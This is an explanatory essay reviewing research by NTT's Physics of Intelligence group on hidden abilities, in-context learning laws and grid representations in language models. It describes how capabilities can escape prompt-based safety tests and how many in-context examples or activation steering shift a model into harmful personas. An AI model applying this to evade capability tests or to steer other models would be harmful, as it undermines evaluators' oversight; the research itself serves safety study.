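These studies give the group good reason to distrust fixes made after training, because fine-tuning often changes too little and editing can do too much damage. There is much weaker evidence that developers can build ethics into a model during pretraining.

Okawa and colleagues come closest to what the theory of change requires, which is a regularity in learning that developers could use to decide what to do. Developers often remove harmful pictures from their training data, but they cannot find every one. Since the diffusion model learned to change shapes only after the number of examples passed a threshold, Okawa and colleagues propose that it may be enough to keep the number of harmful pictures below such a threshold.

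The threshold is hard to find. The small network needed only a handful of pictures to start changing colors, but nobody knows how many a commercial model would need. The researchers also judged the network's abilities by its response to ordinary prompts, which the group's later work on hidden capabilities showed can be misleading. A model below the apparent threshold might therefore still have the ability.

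### What a failed test shows

The same problem affects safety testing. Developers check whether a model can, for example, help someone make a weapon, largely by asking it and scoring the answers. Park and colleagues found that, during training, diffusion models could draw a new combination of concepts long before they did so on request, and they hypothesize that generative models in general have such hidden abilities. If they are right, a model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the testers may not have found the prompt that brings it out.

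Testers can respond by using other prompts, intervening on the model's activations, or briefly fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. But fine-tuning might teach the ability it was supposed to reveal. The control in the story experiment addresses this by comparing the model with a similar one that never had the ability. If the first model learns the task much faster, it probably already had most of the ability.

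For a commercial model, a proper control would mean training a second model from scratch without the relevant data, which would cost about as much as training the first. Intervening on activations takes less computing, but Park and colleagues knew which ability they were looking for, and a tester who doesn't suspect an ability won't look for it. The experiments give good reason to distrust a test that finds no sign of an ability, but they don't provide a way to prove that the ability is absent.

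### Objections to the plan

Most objections to this plan apply to basic AI research in general and do not mention Tanaka's group. One objection is that such research is too slow. In Tanaka's own comparison, thermodynamics came more than a century after the steam engine. AI researchers may not have that long, because many forecasters now expect very powerful AI sooner than they did a few years ago.

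However, a warning can be useful long before a theory is complete. The wrapper study appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release, and developers could have acted on it at once. But neither NTT's 2025 announcement of the group nor NTT Research's *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026) names an AI developer that has changed its training or testing because of the group's results.

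The group's documented influence is mostly through people and citations. Eric Bigelow, who co-wrote the study of image shortcuts, is listed with Lubana under Goodfire on one paper in the 2026 announcement, though he also keeps his NTT affiliation. The group's pruning algorithm had over 750 citations by April 2025, but pruning makes networks smaller and cheaper to run rather than safer.

Another objection is that understanding AI also helps people build more powerful AI. If a law shows how many examples a network needs to acquire an ability, anyone can use that law to produce the ability sooner. NTT treats this as an advantage. NTT Research credits an intern with an algorithm that trained networks 100 times faster than traditional approaches, and *Physics of Intelligence for Trustworthy and Green AI* (Tanaka, 2024) presents trust and energy savings as results of the same research. Ganguli,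 a planned collaborator, wants a science that "explains and improves" intelligence.

The group's results are better judged one at a time. The work on fine-tuning and hidden abilities helps testers more than builders, while the pruning algorithm helps builders more. It is less convincing to defend all the work by arguing that companies advance quickly without any theory, so a little theory makes no difference. If the group's laws are too weak to speed AI up, they are probably also too weak to direct its development.

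More fundamentally, none of these results is a method for giving a model good values. Connectivity-based fine-tuning removes a shortcut that someone has already identified, and filtering keeps an ability out of the model. A synthetic task also requires the researcher to write down the rules that produce the right answers, which is easy for blue triangles, but there are no agreed rules for kindness. The group has started to work on this problem. NTT Research's *NTT Scientists Contribute Fifteen Research Papers to NeurIPS 2025* describes a workshop paper on how traits such as kindness and sycophancy emerge when language models train on artificial games. Explaining how such traits form would be a sensible first step, though it would not settle which traits a model should have.

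Some researchers who study the inside of neural networks would rather work on safety problems directly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on concrete problems where they can measure progress. By that standard, researchers deciding how to spend their time would have to weigh an experiment with triangles against, for example, developing a method to detect when a chatbot is lying.

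The case for theory is that developers can test a model only in the situations they think of, and they need some reason to expect it to behave the same way in the many others it will meet in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute includes learning theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI behave as intended. Researchers at the leading developers have also looked for laws of learning. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. Those laws don't predict which abilities or traits a model will acquire.

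## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Okawa and colleagues were cautious about this question from the start. In their 2023 study of colored shapes, they compared their small networks to laboratory animals. Doctors cannot apply a mechanism found in mice directly to patients, and the team likewise offered its results as hypotheses about large generative models for others to test, not as conclusions.

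The group has since tested some of its ideas on real language models, mostly in work on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. One law from this work predicts the behavior of real models well. Another finding, about how models represent words, was easy to reproduce but has been difficult to explain.

### What a synthetic task can hide

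A synthetic task contains only the structure its designer put in. If a network trained on it follows some law, the law may describe the task rather than the network, because any learner that mastered the task would follow it. Even a law that depends on the network may fail on natural data, which has structure the designer left out.

The square root in the group's percolation law comes from counting links in an invented language, so it may be as much a property of that language as of transformers. The concept-distance rule held only partly for photographs of faces, where some combinations of concepts were more common than others.

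This objection applies to all research on synthetic tasks, and members of the group have raised a version of it. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues complain that researchers study in-context learning on such different toy tasks that nobody knows which findings are general. They conclude that universal claims about in-context learning may be impossible.

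The strongest reply is that a synthetic task lets researchers separate the possible causes by changing either the network or the task while keeping the other fixed. For example, the group found that an LSTM failed to chain functions that a transformer could chain on the same task, so the task alone cannot explain the result. Small transformers also share their basic design and training method with large ones, which arguably makes them more closely related than fruit flies and people.

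But they are trained on different data, and in most of the group's experiments the data determined the outcome. The reply therefore justifies synthetic tasks only as a source of hypotheses.

### Competing strategies

In *Competition Dynamics*, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains. Each chain was a table that gave, for each of ten states, the probability of every possible next state. The number of chains in the training data ranged from 4 to 2,048.

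The network could continue a sequence in two main ways. It could work out which training chain had probably produced the sequence and use that chain's table, or it could estimate a new table from the sequence itself. Suppose state 3 has followed state 7 four times out of five. If the network starts by treating all ten states as equally likely, it estimates the probability that 3 will follow 7 as (1 + 4)/(10 + 5), or one third. Remembering the training chains works better on those chains, but estimating from the sequence also works on new ones.

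Each method has a cruder version that mainly uses how often each state appears, not which state follows which, making four algorithms. A weighted mixture of the four reproduced the network's predictions almost exactly. The weights depended on the number of chains, the length of training and the length of the prompt. With 128 chains, the network predicted new chains well after about 600 training steps, then got worse at this as it came to rely on the chains it had memorized.

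Park and colleagues describe this as a competition between algorithms. That description may be too simple, since *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that one strategy can also help another emerge.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, a paper that Tanaka co-wrote, turned the competition into an equation. They reduced the strategies to two: M, which remembers the training tasks, and G, which generalizes to new ones. The network's prediction is a mixture of them:

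prediction = σ(η) · M + (1 − σ(η)) · G

Here σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The quantity η measures how strongly the network favors memorizing:

η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower M's loss is on the training tasks. C is a penalty for M's greater complexity. The researchers estimated it by compressing the code and data needed for each strategy and comparing the file sizes. Early in training, the penalty is larger than the first term and the network generalizes. As N grows, the first term overtakes the penalty and the network starts to memorize. With more training tasks, M becomes more complex, so the switch comes later.

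Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers: α, γ and an exponent inside C. They fitted them on some combinations of training length and number of tasks, and the equation also predicted the network's behavior on the others. They repeated this across 72 sets of conditions on three kinds of task. On linear regression, one of the three, the equation accounted for an average of 97 percent of the variation in the network's predictions.

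The researchers needed to know M and G exactly, though they did not need to look at the network's weights. They could write down M and G only because they had designed the tasks. No one could write them down for a language model trained on much of the internet.

### A law for real language models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) worked around this problem in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Tanaka is a co-author, along with Lubana and others from Goodfire, Harvard and Stanford. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is far smaller than today's leading models but was trained on natural text.

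They asked the model whether various statements were something it would say, and measured the probability it gave to "Yes" and "No". Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 answered examples that fitted one personality, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The model normally avoids such answers but gives them after enough examples.

The researchers also used activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push its behavior in some direction. They made the vector by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. Their law combines the two influences:

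log-odds of the personality = am + b + γN^(1−α)

N is now the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b reflects how likely the model was to adopt the personality initially. Applying σ to the log-odds gives the probability of an answer that fits the personality.

With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the law gives these probabilities:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds |
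|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% |

The steering moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 9. In general, the halfway point is

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

To test the law, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants to data from some steering strengths, then used them to predict the model's behavior at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personalities. The correlation for the halfway points was 0.97. They also tested two other models of similar size, from Alibaba and Google.

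This is the group's best evidence that a regularity found in synthetic tasks can also hold in real language models. The term γN^(1−α) has the same form in both laws, although N is the number of training steps in one and the number of examples in the other. However, the term came partly from earlier work on large models. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found that examples in a prompt affect these models according to a power law.

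The test was also easier than the correlations suggest. The researchers predicted results at new steering strengths for a personality and model they had already measured. A different personality would need new constants. Many smooth, S-shaped curves would fit one row of the data. It is more impressive that a single set of four constants fits every combination of examples and steering, because this requires the two influences to add together as the law states.

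The law describes only average behavior and choices between two options. Within those limits, it could be useful for safety because it estimates how many examples will abruptly change a model's behavior.

### A map inside the model

The sharpest dispute about the group's work concerns a 2025 paper by Park, Lee and colleagues titled *ICLR*, short for "in-context learning of representations". They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid. Then they took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to a word directly above, below or beside the current one, and listed the words in the order visited. They gave this list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid.

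The model gradually learned to predict valid next words. The researchers averaged its internal activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After about 1,400 words, the plot looked like the grid.

To measure this, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy. If h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 for neighboring words and 0 for all others, the energy is

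E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|²

The energy is low when neighbors on the grid have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganizes its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to perform the task. They suggested that this reorganization happens through a hidden process of energy minimization.

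Park and colleagues considered whether the model was merely copying. A perfect copier needs to see a word only once before it can give a valid next word. By their formula, the chance that a given word has appeared among l random draws from n words is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l. For 16 words this is 96 percent after 50 draws, whereas Llama needed roughly 1,000 words to reach 90 percent accuracy. They took such mismatches as evidence of a more interesting mechanism, but the model could be slower simply because it copies imperfectly.

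### The case for copying

That is roughly the argument of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), a blog post by Arditi for the same conference a year later. An induction circuit is a well-known copying mechanism that uses two kinds of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve the word that came next. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". On a random walk this is always a valid move, so the model can do the task without a map.

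Arditi tested this by disabling the heads that showed each pattern most strongly, out of 1,024 in the model:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Is the grid still visible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

The result for induction heads counts most against the original account. The grid remained, but the model lost most of its accuracy, so the grid alone is not enough for the task.

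The previous-token heads suggest where the grid comes from. On a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbor, so these heads mix each word's activations with those of its neighbors. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors, adding to each one the average of its neighbors' vectors:

new e_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbors j of i

A plot of the random vectors showed no pattern, but after this single step it showed a clear grid. The similarities between the vectors, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, explain why. Long random vectors are almost perpendicular, so their similarity is close to 0. After the mixing step, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a similarity of 0.4, because each now contains a quarter of the other. Two words diagonally apart share two neighbors and have a similarity of 0.1. Words in opposite corners share nothing, so their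 similarity stays close to 0. The mixing step therefore produces similarities that reflect the grid's layout without any search for it.

This also weakens Park and colleagues' comparison with the brain. They note that brain scans of people who had seen similar walks showed a comparable map. If simple averaging is enough to produce such a map, the resemblance is poor evidence that brains and language models work alike.

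Arditi acknowledges that the imitation has one simple step, whereas the real model has many layers and its attention heads transform information before adding it. Arditi also says it is unclear why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads are active from the first words. The post covers only the 4×4 grid, where copying is enough, and Arditi notes that other tasks may require more.

### Is the map only a by-product?

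Tanaka had by then helped develop a theory that fills some of these gaps. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, assume that attention mostly links a word to itself, to its neighbors on the grid, to all words equally or to the start of the text. In their measurements of Llama, these four patterns accounted for over 70 percent of the attention. Under this assumption, each layer averages a word's vector with those of its neighbors. Repeated averaging first removes sharp differences between neighbors and leaves the gradual changes across the whole grid, which the plot displays.

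The theory also suggests why the grid appears late. A word's average activation settles only after the word has occurred many times with different neighbors. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the position in the text, so a text a hundred times as long reduces the bound by a factor of ten.

The theory also made a new prediction, that the model should tolerate mistakes in the walk. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the moves with jumps to random words, the model eventually stopped predicting invalid moves.

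Yang and colleagues revised the group's earlier explanation, arguing that averaging produces both the grid and the falling energy. They argue that falling energy is not the fundamental cause of the grid because this would not explain why a model minimizes energy, and because the energy never reaches zero, although that would be easy to achieve. Their explanation is close to Arditi's view of where the grid comes from, but they take the attention patterns as given and do not explain how training produces them.

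Arditi's case is weaker on the separate question of whether the model uses the grid. In an appendix, Park and colleagues report shifting the current word's activations along the two directions of the plot to another word's position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the shift. The blogger jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that contained most of the grid, and accuracy fell from 89 to 70 percent. Removing three random directions had no effect. This was a small test by one person, with a single arrangement of words, but it agrees with the earlier result. The grid seems to contribute to the predictions, even though the model makes them mostly by copying.

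It does not seem to help with much else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the grid in four other models and then asked the models to use it. In one test, the walk appeared in the user's message, so a few formatting symbols separated it from the model's answer. The models then struggled to name a valid next word, although their internal maps were just as good. A copying circuit that depends on the current word might fail in this way, because the current item is now a formatting symbol.

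In a second test, the prompt followed the walk with several examples of a rule, such as going from each word to the one two places below it, and then asked for a new case. On the 4×4 grid, the models were right at most about 40 percent of the time. Some scored over 75 percent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so these models could follow the rule but not apply it to the map they had formed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. Lepori and colleagues call the maps largely "inert", meaning researchers can detect them but the model makes little use of them.

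### Real patterns, wrong causes

Several independent researchers have reproduced the grid, so there is little doubt that it exists. But Park and colleagues were too quick to infer from when it appeared that it makes the model's predictions possible. This matters for safety because someone who found such a map inside a model might conclude that the model could use it to plan a route, but Lepori and colleagues found that models often cannot.

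The same caution applies to the law for in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the log-odds as the model's belief in a personality, which examples and steering both update. Within the range they measured, the equation would predict behavior equally well if nothing inside the model resembled a belief, but where it stops working depends on what causes the behavior. They found that the pattern breaks down when steering is too strong, and that steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They offer several possible reasons, but the law gives no basis for choosing among them.
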